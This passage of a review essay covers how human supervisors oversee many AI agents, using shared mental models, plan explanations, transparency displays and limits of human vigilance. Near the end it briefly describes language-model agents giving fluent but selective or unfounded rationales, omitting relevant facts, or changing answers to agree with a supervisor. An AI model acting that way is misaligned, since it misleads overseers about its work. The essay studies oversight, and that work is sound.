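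Some of this variation came from the choice of method. The correlation with team process was 0.27 when researchers used relatedness ratings, 0.17 with concept maps or card sorting, and −0.05 with questionnaires. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus conclude that only methods that capture how knowledge is organised predict team process. They also say that relatedness ratings predict it better than concept maps because the two confidence intervals don't overlap, but their table gives the intervals as 0.27 to 0.27 and 0.07 to 0.27. The first interval has no width, and six studies can't estimate a correlation that precisely, so the ranking is less certain than it looks. Teams with more similar models tended to perform better whichever method researchers used.

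DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus left out studies that compared members' models with an expert's, so their averages reflect only how similar members' models were to each other. By that measure, the drone crew would count as a team with excellent shared models. Correlations also can't show whether shared models or good teamwork came first. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus describe each as shaping the other, so some teams may think alike because they already work well together.

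DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus's larger meta-analysis of the same year, *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork*, covered 231 correlations from 65 studies and included other forms of team knowledge, such as knowing who knows what. It found strong positive relationships between team knowledge and team process, but these varied with the type of team and how much members' tasks relied on one another. Shared mental models would probably help the supervisor of a collective more than the supervisor of parallel agents, who would benefit little because those agents have nothing to coordinate.

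### Writing the model down

People build mental models without trying, but a designer has to decide what an agent will represent about its team. Matthias Scheutz, Scott DeLoach and Julie Adams published a framework for this in 2017. *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* (Lindley, Burlin and colleagues, 2026) describes the framework as making goals, roles, capabilities and beliefs explicit so that robots can work with people more easily.

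Suppose a supervisor and two robots are looking for leaks in a factory. Their shared goal is to check both floors. Robot A inspects the upper floor and robot B the lower, and only B can close valves. Robot A keeps a record of the team's goal, roles and capabilities, and a separate record of the supervisor's beliefs. The supervisor believes valve 3 is shut, because B reported it shut an hour ago. When A finds the valve open, it corrects its own record of the valve. It can then work out that the supervisor is mistaken and needs to know, and that B is the robot to send. An agent without such records would have to report everything to everyone or guess what mattered.

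Every entry has to change as the work goes on. A finished goal comes off the list, a role passes to another robot when the first one fails, a broken gripper removes a capability, and a belief changes when the message gets through. The agents might also estimate the supervisor's workload, so that robot A would report an open valve at once but wait to report a flickering lamp until the supervisor was less busy. Fan and Yen (2011), cited by Lindley and colleagues, explored matching the information that agents share to people's cognitive load.

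Written models help with oversight because a supervisor can read them. If the goal is wrongly recorded as checking one floor, the supervisor can correct it before any robot moves. Software can also help look for mismatches between team members' models. Lindley and colleagues report that Seo and colleagues (2021) used software in simulated healthcare to infer from people's actions that team members held different models. But the designers first had to specify the task and how each member would behave. Lindley and colleagues also say that such computational models often come from controlled settings, with known teams working at the same time.

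Developers of agents built on language models usually write shared knowledge, such as the goal, the specification and the decisions so far, into files that the agents read before they act. But Gloaguen and colleagues (2026), cited by Lindley and colleagues, found that such files made agents more expensive to run and did not generally make them more successful.

### Going over the work afterwards

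Soldiers and medical trainees often build a shared understanding in an after-action review. Members of a military team go over the mission alone and then together, and try to decide whether each mistake came from what someone saw, what they decided or how they carried it out. *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (Gu, Siu and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that lets a person do this with an agent.

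Gu and colleagues use the video game Minecraft, where a person and an agent have 15 minutes to build a house. Afterwards the person watches two synchronised videos, one from each builder's point of view, with marks on the timeline where the agent made a decision. The person can also ask questions in a chat window beside the videos. The language model that answers has no access to the videos, but it has a log of events and a description of how the agent makes decisions. In one example, the agent keeps chopping wood although the person already has enough for the whole house. The person asks which phase of its program the agent was in, learns why it kept chopping, and can plan around that next time.

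Gu and colleagues have not yet shown that the tool works. They propose an experiment but report no results from participants. People would build three houses, with or without a review after each, while the researchers add random faults to what the agent perceives, decides or does and check whether people notice. Gu and colleagues also cite two earlier projects that used language models to explain robots' logs, and in both the explanations were sometimes inaccurate. In a review, a clear but false explanation could lead everyone to agree on the wrong cause.

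### An agent that divides the job as people do

Another way to share a model is to build the agent around the steps that people already have in mind. *Implicitly Aligning Humans and Autonomous Agents through Shared Task Abstractions* (Aroca-Ouellette et al., 2025) tries this in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks make and serve as many soups as they can. Most agents for this game learn a single rule that maps what they see directly to their next movement. In the paper's agent, one part chooses a subtask, such as fetching an onion or serving a soup, and another works out the movements.

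They compared the split agent with two standard agents trained on the same kinds of partner, with 47 people in the first comparison and 24 in the second. Each person played with the split agent and one standard agent in up to five kitchens, for 80 seconds at a time. In each comparison, teams with the split agent scored at least 18% more overall. People preferred the split agent 58% of the time in the first comparison and 65% in the second, and they rated it easier to understand.

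The gains were significant in three of the five kitchens. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues say the standard agents in the other two were already close to the best score two humans had achieved, which left less room to improve.

Sharing may not have caused the improvement. The split agent also did better with artificial partners, including one that moved at random and so couldn't have shared its idea of a subtask. When the researchers rearranged the kitchens and paired each agent with a copy of itself, the standard agents averaged 10.6 and 8.7, against 111.9 and 127.3 for the split versions. Dividing the job into subtasks evidently makes the agent a better cook whoever its partner is. The players' ratings suggest that they found the split agent easier to follow, but the experiment can't separate that benefit from the agent's greater skill. It also paired each person with only one agent, and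 the person's job was to cook, not to catch the agent's mistakes.

### When knowing the agents made people check less

Narayanan and Feigh came closer to testing supervision. They asked 80 people, recruited online, to manage relief for a city after a storm. On each of 12 tasks, a participant placed food and a generator on a map. One agent suggested where to put the food and another where to put the generator. To avoid overloading the participant, each agent also condensed the data on flooding and no-go areas into a summary map, which the participant saw instead of the raw data.

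The researchers varied two things across four groups of 20. In two of the groups, the agents had compatible models of each other, so their summary maps were identical. In the other two, the agents processed the data differently, and their maps could conflict. Separately, half of the participants received a team model, which was a set of instructions about how the agents' maps could become inconsistent and what errors would follow.

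When the agents agreed, the team model did not significantly change the quality of people's decisions (p = 0.84). Narayanan and Feigh had made the shared map wrong on six of the 12 tasks, and participants had no second map to compare it with. The drone crew had the same problem, but here the agents share the mistake and the supervisor can't see it.

When the agents conflicted, people without the team model made better decisions on average than people with it. They also opened more of the information and took longer over each decision, and Narayanan and Feigh think the visible inconsistency made them more vigilant. People with the model reported less effort and mental demand and accepted more of the agents' suggestions, but they were no better at telling which suggestions to accept. Narayanan and Feigh suggest that the instructions gave them an "illusion of understanding".

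The abstract puts more weight on the benefits and says that an accurate model improved decisions over time. In the conflict condition, people with the team model improved significantly, by about 1.03 percentage points per task, while those without it improved by 0.57, which was not significant. But each figure has an uncertainty of 0.4, so the difference between them could easily be chance. Twelve tasks are also too few to show whether people with the model would eventually have overtaken those without it.

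These results count against the assumption that a supervisor who understands the agents will also check them more carefully. The participants who understood the agents less checked them more, and got better results by doing so. This doesn't mean that supervisors are better off ignorant. The participants were not experts, and the team model came from instructions rather than long experience. Those who had the model also worked faster and with less strain, which would matter to someone supervising twenty agents.

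### Who has a model of whom

In both experiments, the sharing went mostly one way. Narayanan and Feigh told people about the agents, but the agents had no model of the people. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues gave their agent a human-like list of subtasks, but left an explicit model of its partner to future work. Lindley and colleagues make the same criticism of explainable AI, where the person often learns about the system but the system has no model of the person.

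A related weakness of language models is that they do less than people to check that they and their partner understand each other, and seem to respond as if this understanding already existed (Shaikh and colleagues, 2024, cited by Lindley and colleagues). The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman would stop comparing AI systems to teammates, because he thinks the comparison may mislead users about what a system can do. He prefers terms such as "supertools", which make clear that the person is in charge.

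The National Academies committee accepted that current systems fell well short of good teammates, but kept the term because it shows designers what to aim for. The committee also denied that teammates have to be equals, pointing out that soldiers have long worked with animals. This seems reasonable for oversight, because the supervisor needs to predict what the agents will do, whereas an agent can manage with a much smaller model of what the supervisor wants and already knows, and which decisions to refer upward.

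An agent can fill some gaps in that smaller model by asking questions. Lindley and colleagues followed four members of a scientific team who had their agent ask them structured questions, one at a time, before it wrote any analysis. Three people gave three different answers to one question. They had not realised that they disagreed, and they could settle the matter before the agent built anything on it. But much of the discussion that followed never reached the agent because nobody typed it in, so the people came away with a better shared model than the agent did.

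### How much a large group needs to share

Complete sharing of mental models is not feasible in a large group. If a supervisor and 20 agents each kept a model of every other member, they would need 21 × 20 = 420 models. With 100 agents, they would need 10,100, and the supervisor would have to keep 100 of them in mind.

Advocates reply that a team can share a mental model without everyone knowing everything. A statistician and a biologist can work together without learning each other's subjects, so long as each knows what the other can do and when to ask. Narayanan and Feigh say that members' models should converge on shared expectations, not on the same information. For a supervisor, this might mean knowing the roles and what should happen at each handover, such as who checks the work and what the next agent needs to know. The scientists Lindley and colleagues studied had trouble with handovers.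 They passed on code and analyses written by agents, which showed what the agent had done but often not why, so the next person had to work out the reasons.

Research on human teams gives this reply some support. *The cognitive underpinnings of effective teamwork* (Mesmer-Magnus, Niler and colleagues, 2017) updated the 2010 meta-analysis and compared knowledge that members hold in common with complementary knowledge, which is divided among them. Complementary knowledge had the stronger link with how well teams worked together but, in a reversal of the 2010 result, common knowledge had the stronger link with performance. So it would be rash to tell a supervisor that knowing the roles is enough.

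Shared models may also matter less where a team has a good chain of command. *Conditioning team cognition* (2023), a later meta-analysis, found that team knowledge matters most when a team has few substitutes for it, such as leadership, structure or technology. If the same holds for agents, roles and permissions can partly replace shared models, and a supervisor needs the most detailed model of the agents whose work those rules don't determine.

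### Keeping the model up to date

A software update made the drone crew's shared mental model inaccurate. The crew members still agreed with each other, so a test of how similar their mental models were would have missed the problem. Supervisors of language-model agents face the same problem whenever a developer replaces the underlying model, edits the instructions or adds a tool.

The written record can also become outdated. Lindley and colleagues report that between March and October 2026, their group at Microsoft Research kept goals, specifications and meeting transcripts (186 by the time of writing) in a common store that people and agents could both use. The agents consulted the goals and specifications first, but the group often didn't update these when its thinking changed in meetings. An agent could therefore follow the recorded goal and still do work that nobody wanted any more.

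In another team they studied, seven machine-learning researchers and managers met regularly to realign their plans. Between meetings, people held slightly different ideas of what they believed was the same objective, and often nobody noticed until the next meeting. Agents made this worse by producing more code and analysis than any one person could keep up with.

Lindley and colleagues therefore treat shared understanding as something a team has to keep rebuilding. They propose showing the status of each goal or plan, such as whether it is current or superseded and whether everyone accepts it. Constant checking would take too much time, so they would concentrate it on "consequential moments", such as handovers, when someone is about to act on a record that may be out of date and a mistake would be hard to undo or would spread to others. They acknowledge that they have not tested the framework,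 and their evidence comes from two small studies and their own workplace.

After each update, the drone crew could rebuild their shared mental model with a simple prediction test. Each person says what the drone will do if it loses its signal, and then they switch off the radio and watch. If a hundred drones run the same software, one test covers them all. Language-model agents are harder to test this way because two copies of the same agent may have read different files and messages, so one copy's behavior is a weaker guide to the other's.

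## The case for agents that explain their joint plans

If a hundred agents explain their joint plan before acting, a supervisor might be able to judge it without a mental model detailed enough to predict what each agent will do. The supervisor could then reject a bad plan instead of having to undo its effects later. Researchers in automated planning have worked out fairly precisely what some of these explanations should contain, and in certain cases they can prove that an explanation is sufficient. They have less often tested whether the explanations help a person supervise a group.

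### What a joint plan has to account for

A robot that works alone can explain its plan by listing its steps and the reason for each, but a group also has to explain how its members work together. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2022), in *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe a drone and two ground robots that have to rescue a victim, clear an obstacle and put out a fire. Rescuing the victim takes the drone and one ground robot, clearing the obstacle takes both ground robots, and the fire is behind the obstacle. A supervisor would want to know which robots do each job, in what order, which robots are waiting for others, and why ground robot 2 goes to the victim when ground robot 1 could have gone.

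Separate explanations from each robot can hide a fault in the plan. Suppose the drone is waiting for ground robot 1, ground robot 1 is waiting for ground robot 2, and ground robot 2 is waiting for the drone. Each can give a true and sensible reason for waiting, but none will ever move. The supervisor can see the problem only by putting the three reasons together.

However, a full description of the group's behaviour would be far too long. If each robot can choose among five actions, three robots have 125 possible combinations of actions at any moment, and ten robots have nearly ten million. Any usable explanation has to omit almost all of this, and the methods differ mainly in what they include.

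### Correcting what the supervisor believes

One approach is to explain a plan by giving the supervisor only the facts they are missing. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, argue that people usually find a good plan puzzling because their beliefs about the task differ from the planner's. Earlier planning software justified a plan in terms of its own model of the task, an approach the paper calls a "soliloquy". That works for an engineer who knows the software well, but other people may hold a different model without realising it.

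Their method, model reconciliation, compares two models. P is the planner's model, which contains the starting situation, the goal, and what each action requires, changes and costs. S is the model that the planner presumes the supervisor has. C(π, P) is the cost of a plan π according to the planner's model, and C(π, S) is its cost according to the supervisor's. If a model rules the plan out, its cost there is infinite. Let best(P) and best(S) be the costs of the cheapest plans in the two models. The plan needs explaining when it is the best one for the planner but looks wasteful or impossible to the supervisor:

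C(π, P) = best(P), but C(π, S) > best(S)

The software then looks for the smallest set of corrections, all taken from P, that turn S into a new model S′ in which the same plan is also the best:

C(π, S′) = best(S′)

Chakraborti and colleagues call this a minimally complete explanation. They also allow partial explanations, which narrow the gap between the plan's cost and the lowest cost without closing it. The later textbook *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) defines an explanation by the stricter condition.

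#### Two robots and a closed door

Suppose robots A and B have to carry crates from a store to a workshop. The direct route passes through a door and takes each robot 3 minutes, while the long way round takes 7. The door is closed, so the planner sends both robots the long way, which takes a total of 14 robot-minutes. The supervisor thinks the door is open and expects a total of 6.

The supervisor also doesn't know that the door is locked, or that robot A has a new arm that can open unlocked doors. The software could report all three differences, but it only needs to report that the door is closed. Once the supervisor knows this, and still believes that neither robot can open the door, the detour is the best plan left. In the notation above, C(π, S) is 14 and best(S) is 6. After the correction, C(π, S′) and best(S′) are both 14.

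That explanation can stop working. If the supervisor later learns about A's arm, they will think A should have opened the door. Even with a minute added for opening it while both robots wait, the direct route would cost 8, so the detour would look wasteful again. Explaining that the door is closed and locked avoids this problem, because no further fact from the planner's model can make the direct route possible. Chakraborti and colleagues call such an explanation monotonic. It can be longer than the minimal one, but it is probably better for a supervisor who keeps learning about the agents during the job.

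The short explanation also gives the supervisor a specific fact to check. A supervisor who walked through the door a minute ago knows the planner is wrong about it, perhaps because of a faulty sensor. Chakraborti and colleagues mention that a person could respond to an explanation by correcting the robot's model instead of their own. This matters for oversight because the method otherwise treats every difference between the models as the supervisor's mistake.

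#### How far the method reaches

Chakraborti and colleagues tested the method on standard planning problems, creating the "human" models by randomly deleting parts of the planner's model. In problems about stacking blocks and driving a planetary rover, the models differed in ten places, but one to three corrections were enough to explain the plan. In delivery problems with five differences, the shortest explanations needed four or five corrections, so the software could leave out one at most.

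Finding the shortest explanation can take a long time, because the software may have to try many sets of corrections and solve the planning problem again for each. Ten differences produce 1,024 possible sets. In a separate test with block-stacking problems, the search took at most 19 seconds with three differences and up to nearly two hours with ten. Chakraborti and colleagues also tried a faster approximate version, which doesn't guarantee that the plan is the best one in the corrected model.

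Several explanations may also have the same length. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) reports that people value some more than others, even though they are equivalent in theory. The number of corrections is therefore only a rough measure of how useful an explanation is.

The method also assumes that the planner knows what the supervisor believes. Chakraborti and colleagues acknowledge that in practice the software would have to learn this, but they set the problem aside. In the example, a planner that wrongly assumes the supervisor knows about the door will explain nothing. And if no coordinating agent plans for the whole group, each agent may have its own model of the task, and there is no single P to compare with the supervisor's.

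A planner can avoid explaining by choosing a plan that the supervisor already expects, if one is possible. The expected plan isn't possible when the door is closed. If the door were open but slow to pass through, the robots could still use it. This would take longer but wouldn't surprise the supervisor. That may be sensible for a minor, routine job, though it leaves the supervisor with the wrong belief.

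For joint plans, the most doubtful assumption is that the supervisor can plan as well as the software. Someone who learns that a door is closed can see why two robots take the long way, but even a person who knows every relevant fact about ten agents can't see at a glance which division of work is best. Supervisors of larger groups need explanations that reduce how much reasoning they have to do, as well as supplying missing facts.

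### Routes that a picture can show

A supervisor of agents that move through a shared space may first want to know that they won't collide. In 2020, Shaull Almagor and Morteza Lahijanian proposed a way to show this, which *Conflict-Based Search for Explainable Multi-Agent Path Finding* (2022) sets out formally. The software divides the plan into periods and draws the agents' paths as lines in a separate picture for each period. No two agents use the same place within a period, even at different times, so the supervisor can confirm that they won't collide by seeing that the lines in each picture don't touch.

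Suppose robot A travels west to east across a grid, starting two squares before a junction and stopping four squares beyond it. Robot B comes from the north, starting five squares before the junction and stopping two squares beyond it. A reaches the junction on its second move and B on its fifth, so they don't collide. But a single picture of the plan shows their paths crossing, so the supervisor has to work out the timing to know that the plan is safe.

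The software avoids this by splitting the plan after the fourth move. In the picture of moves one to four, A crosses the junction while B is still north of it. In the picture of the remaining moves, A finishes its journey well to the east while B crosses. The lines don't touch in either picture.

To split the plan into pictures, the software extends each period until the next move would put a robot on a square that another robot has already used in that period. It then starts a new period with a new picture. This procedure gives the fewest possible pictures for a finished plan, and its running time grows polynomially rather than exponentially with the size of the plan.

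A different plan might need fewer pictures but take longer. In the example, the robots make 13 moves in total and the supervisor needs two pictures. If B went around behind A's starting square instead, the plan would take 19 moves, but the lines would never touch and one picture would be enough. Few supervisors would accept six extra moves to save one picture, but the choice is harder if a short plan for thirty robots needs forty pictures. *MAPS-X* (2020), which applies the method to robots that move freely instead of from square to square, warns that splitting a finished plan can produce too many pictures to be acceptable. In that case, the planner has to account for the number of pictures while it chooses the routes.

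Limiting the number of pictures used to explain a plan makes planning much harder. Without the limit, software can find collision-free routes for any fixed number of agents in polynomial time. Almagor and Lahijanian proved that the problem becomes NP-complete with it, even for two agents. Nobody knows a method guaranteed to solve every large case of such a problem quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Software may still solve many practical cases, but it isn't guaranteed to produce a short explanation on demand.

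The supervisor can also use the pictures to judge the effect of delays. Within a period, the robots can't collide even if one is slow, because no other robot will enter any of its squares. The plan therefore stays safe if every robot waits for the others to finish a period before it starts the next. In the single picture of the 13-move plan, by contrast, a three-move delay to A could put both robots on the junction at once.

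The same idea could help with coding agents, with files in place of squares. A plan would be easier to check if it were divided into periods in which no two agents changed the same file. The check would be weaker than it is for robots, because an agent can break another agent's work by changing a function in a different file. For both robots and code, such a picture shows that the agents stay apart but doesn't explain why each was given its route or files.

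### Asking for a different division of work

Supervisors often want to know why the software chose its plan over one they had in mind. Chakraborti and colleagues cite psychological research that describes explanations as typically contrastive, meaning that people want to know why one thing happened instead of another. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) gives a procedure for answering such questions. The software adds the supervisor's suggested alternative to the planning problem as a constraint, solves the problem again and compares the two plans.

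In the earlier cost example, a supervisor might ask why agent A does not take role 1, where its own cost is lowest. Putting A there would raise the lowest possible total cost from 7 to 13, because A's cost would fall by 1 but B's would rise by 7.

This answer is useful because the supervisor doesn't have to imagine the other assignments. The software also doesn't need a model of what the supervisor believes, which avoids the main difficulty with model reconciliation. If the alternative is impossible, perhaps because A lacks a camera that role 1 requires, the software finds no plan and can report that.

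The supervisor may also spot a mistake in the costs. Someone who knows that B is already standing next to the site for role 2 will wonder why the software gives it a cost of 9 there. After correcting that figure, the supervisor can ask again and see whether the answer changes. But this only works if the supervisor asks about the right alternative. They may not question a bad assignment that looks reasonable, and someone supervising fifty agents can't ask about every one.

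### Summarising behaviour that agents have learned

All these methods need a plan or a model that the software can inspect. Agents that learn by trial and error often have neither. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, a group of agents practises a task many times and adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. The group learns a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each combination of actions in each situation. The policy may work well, but it contains no list of jobs for a supervisor to read.

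Boggess and colleagues produce that list by recording how the robots behave under the trained policy. A person first chooses some yes-or-no features, such as whether a robot has detected the victim or finished the rescue. The software tracks how these features change as the robots act and counts how often each situation leads to each of the others. These counts form a simplified map of the policy. For the drone and two ground robots, with six features, the map had 63 situations and 577 transitions.

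The software then looks for the most probable route through the map from the start to the end of the mission. The probability of a route is the product of the probabilities of its steps. By giving each step a length of −log p, where p is its probability, the software turns this product into a sum, and it can then use a standard algorithm for finding the shortest path. Finally, it discards everything except the moments at which robots complete a job. The 577 transitions shrink to a chart like this one:

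| Robot | First job | Second job | Third job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | Rescue victim | | Fight fire |
| Ground robot 1 | | Clear obstacle | |
| Ground robot 2 | Rescue victim | Clear obstacle | |

A supervisor can see from the chart who works with whom and in what order. The software can also answer questions about when robots do something, why they don't do it in a particular situation, and what they do under certain conditions. For these answers, Boggess and colleagues added a filter based on which jobs need cooperation. Without it, the answer to "When does the drone rescue the victim?" included the irrelevant fire and obstacle and left out the ground robot that the drone needs. The unfiltered method was also still running after an hour on the larger tasks, while the filtered one handled 19 warehouse robots in under four seconds.

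Boggess and colleagues tested the explanations on 116 people, recruited mostly through university mailing lists. Participants answered an average of 1.8 out of 2 questions correctly with charts and 0.9 with animations of the same behaviour. They averaged 5.2 out of 6 with the filtered answers and 2.3 with the unfiltered ones. The paper describes a paired test, but the reported statistics match a test that treats every answer as independent, which overstates the certainty. The differences are large enough that this probably doesn't change the conclusion.

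The charts doubled participants' scores, but participants did not rate them significantly higher than the animations for satisfaction, trust or understanding. So asking supervisors which explanation they like would be a poor way to choose one. Participants had to show that they could read an explanation correctly, for example by saying which robots have to clear the obstacle, but they did not have to decide whether the robots were behaving badly.

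Boggess and colleagues describe their summaries as sound because every transition in the map corresponds to at least one decision that the software observed. A summary therefore can't include a step that the policy never took, but it can easily omit steps that matter. It won't show a dangerous action that never occurred during observation, or anything that the chosen features don't capture.

Even the most probable sequence may be unlikely. If a route has seven steps and the policy takes each with a probability of 0.8, the whole sequence will happen only about 21% of the time, so a supervisor who plans around the chart would be wrong on most missions. Printing that probability beside the chart would help, as perhaps would adding the most common ways the mission goes differently.

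*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) addresses the harder case where the agents have no common policy and each chooses its own actions. A single fixed sequence suits these agents less well, since two agents working separately may finish their jobs in either order. A chart would need to distinguish an order that the task requires from one that happened in most runs.

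### What to show the supervisor

Planning researchers ask which facts or comparisons justify a plan. Human-factors researchers have started from the supervisor's side and asked what a person needs to see while the agents work. Jessie Chen's group, which developed RoboLeader, proposed the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency model in 2014. Its three levels follow the three levels of situation awareness:

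- Level 1 covers what the agent is doing, including its current state, goal and plan.
- Level 2 covers its reasoning, including the constraints and trade-offs behind the plan.
- Level 3 covers what it expects to happen, how likely the plan is to succeed, and how uncertain these predictions are.

A display might show that a drone is flying to the harbour (level 1), that it is going because it is the fastest vehicle available (level 2), and that it should arrive in six minutes unless the fog thickens (level 3). The supervisor doesn't need to go through the levels in order. Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, notes that Chen suggested a supervisor in a hurry may need only the action and the expected outcome, but adds that nobody had tested this.

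#### The experiment with several vehicles

Mercado and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, tested the model with people who directed a mixed group of simulated uncrewed vehicles. On each mission, an agent recommended one plan and offered a second choice. Its recommendation was wrong on three of every eight missions because the agent did not account for outside information, such as the commander's intentions or new intelligence. Participants received that information, so they had some basis for disagreeing.

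Everyone completed eight missions with each of three displays. One showed only the basic plan, another added the agent's reasons, and the fullest display also showed what the agent was uncertain about, such as how fog would affect a vehicle's speed. Bhaskara gives the results for the two fuller displays and the improvement at each stage, from which the figures for the basic display follow:

| Display | Accepted a correct recommendation | Rejected a wrong recommendation |
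|---|---:|---:|
| Plan only | 76% | 55% |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% |
| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% |

Reasons helped people with both kinds of decision. Information about uncertainty made little difference when the agent was right but helped considerably when it was wrong. Participants did not rate their workload higher or take longer to decide with the fuller displays.

These percentages imply that people chose the right plan on about 5.5 of eight missions with the basic display, which showed only the plan, 6.4 with reasons added and 6.9 with uncertainty as well. Someone who accepted every recommendation would have been right on five, so people with the basic display did little better than that. People with the fullest display still accepted about one in five of the wrong recommendations.

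This is good evidence that an explanation can improve a supervisor's decisions, but the task was rather favourable to explanations. Participants considered one recommendation at a time and chose between two plans. Bhaskara notes that the supporting information was always accurate, even when a recommendation was wrong.

#### When more information did not help

Later experiments had more mixed results. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) describes a replication that separated predictions from information about uncertainty. People again performed best with the fullest display, but this time they took longer to decide. In another study, participants monitored a robot that carried supplies for soldiers. They understood its reasoning and anticipated its next state better when the display included predictions, but adding information about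 uncertainty did not help further.

An experiment with RoboLeader shows that adding detail to an explanation can cancel its benefit. Participants guided a convoy while RoboLeader recommended route changes. Some saw only the recommendation, some also saw a reason such as "Dense Fog", and some saw the reason together with the age of the report it came from. The reason alone made people less likely to accept bad recommendations, but those who also saw the report's age did about as badly as those who saw no reason. They probably did not know how to interpret the age, since an hour-old report of fog might mean that the fog had cleared or that it had spread. People also reported more trust in RoboLeader in the two conditions in which they did worse.

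In a follow-up, participants could see information about both routes for themselves, and the reasons no longer helped in general. The reasons seemed to worsen performance among people who described themselves as prone to complacency. A supervisor who can already see the evidence may gain little from an agent's account of it.

Bhaskara reviewed five early studies and concluded that giving reasons generally improved performance, but that adding further information sometimes undid the improvement. The evidence has grown slowly. A systematic search published five years later, *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022), found 17 controlled experiments. These findings suggest that an explanation should contain what the supervisor needs for the decision at hand, and that designers should test each addition instead of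 assuming it will help.

Chen's group has since extended the model so that the supervisor also gives information to the agent. If an agent reports that its plan respects three constraints, a supervisor who knows that one no longer applies can tell the agent to ignore it and plan again. Like a contrastive question, this lets the supervisor use the explanation to change the plan.

### When the explanation is only prose

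Agents built on language models can explain a joint plan fluently and answer almost any question about it. A coordinating agent might write that it gave the export feature to agent 2 because agent 1 was busy with the pagination fault. This explanation resembles the contrastive answers above, but it usually isn't based on a calculation. The coordinating agent may not have compared any other assignment, and may have chosen agent 2 only because it was next on the list.

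Mirsky and colleagues warn that a fluent rationale can make people more likely to accept a recommendation even if it doesn't identify what the recommendation was based on. Even when a language model writes out its reasoning step by step, it can leave out factors that influenced the answer. A supervisor therefore can't assume that the supporting information is true, as it always was in Mercado and colleagues' experiment.

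Omissions are a particular problem in a language model's explanations. Model reconciliation also leaves things out, but the software may omit a fact only if the plan is still the best one in the supervisor's model without it. A language model follows no such rule when it decides what to mention. Mirsky and colleagues point out that someone can change another person's decision by choosing which true facts to disclose. The coordinating agent could accurately describe how it divided the work and still not mention that both agents will edit the same file.

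Designers can recover some of the guarantees by having the agents write the plan in a fixed form, with an owner, a list of files and a list of prerequisites for each task. An ordinary program can then find circular waiting, tasks without an owner, and periods in which two agents would change the same file. It can also compare the agents' later actions with the plan. These checks apply only to what the agents wrote down, so they will miss a prerequisite that the agents left out. Mirsky and colleagues make the same point about systems that extract arguments from text and apply formal rules to them. Even perfectly reliable rules can give a wrong result if the extraction is wrong.

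They want interfaces to keep links to the evidence and to let people correct a premise and see how the conclusion changes. A language model can make this look easier than it is. When a supervisor objects that agent 1 is free after all, the model can write a new justification for the same assignment, or change the assignment to agree with the supervisor, without working out which assignment is better.

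A safer arrangement would have planning software choose the assignment and calculate the alternatives. The language model would only translate the supervisor's question into a constraint and the result back into a sentence. The supervisor could see the constraint before the software runs and notice if "keep A away from the database" had become "give A no tasks". The language model could still mistranslate the result, so the display should show the calculated costs beside the sentence. This suits work whose tasks and costs someone can write down in advance, such as deliveries or inspections. It helps less with open-ended programming or research, where the agents discover many tasks as they go and nobody has reliable costs to put into the planner.

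## The case that human attention sets the limit

Showing calculated costs beside a coordinating agent's sentence helps only if the supervisor looks at them and still knows the work well enough to notice a wrong figure. Roles and shared mental models depend on the supervisor in much the same way. Since the 1940s, human-factors researchers have collected evidence that people are poor at watching automation, and that better automation can make them worse at it. If that is right, reorganising the agents changes what the supervisor has to watch but not how well they can watch it.

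### What automation leaves for people to do

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge set out the argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper mostly about process plants. Designers often automate because they think operators are unreliable, but they can automate only the parts of the job they understand. The operator keeps the rest, which usually means watching the automation and taking over when it fails. Failures tend to call for unusual actions, so the operator needs more skill than normal, but the automation has taken away the chance to practice.

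An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting with a few smooth actions, while a beginner overshoots and the output swings around the target. An operator who has only watched the automation for a long time may have lost this skill, and may not know whether the swings come from the original fault or from their own corrections.

Bainbridge also describes how operators lose their long-term knowledge of how the plant behaves. This knowledge develops through use and feedback, and people forget what they rarely use. She reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack those skills. A software company whose reviewers all learned to program before they had agents may be in the same position.

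The other kind is knowledge of what the process is doing now. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for the process. They built up predictions and half-made decisions, which a list of current readings can't replace. An operator who has to respond to an alarm immediately has no time to do this.

Checking the automation's decisions is harder still. Companies install computers to make decisions faster and weigh more factors than a person can, so the operator can't follow each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task". The work is also dull and carries a lot of responsibility. She knew of one plant where managers had to be present at night, or the operators would switch the process to manual.

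### Watching for something that rarely happens

Attention declines even when a person has only one thing to watch. Bainbridge relies on research by Norman Mackworth, who studied this problem for the Royal Air Force because radar operators were missing targets. His participants watched a pointer move round a blank dial, one small step each second, and pressed a key on the rare occasions it jumped twice as far. They missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter over the rest of the two-hour watch. Bainbridge concluded that even a highly motivated person can't watch a nearly unchanging display effectively for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

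Watching Mackworth's dial is more like watching one reliable agent than watching fifty. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake once in every 50 hours of work. A supervisor can expect about one mistake a week from one such agent, but one an hour from fifty. With fifty agents, the supervisor therefore gets regular practice in dealing with mistakes. But each mistake could come from any of the fifty agents, and a supervisor who divides an hour equally among them has only 72 seconds for each.

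### Complacency when there is other work

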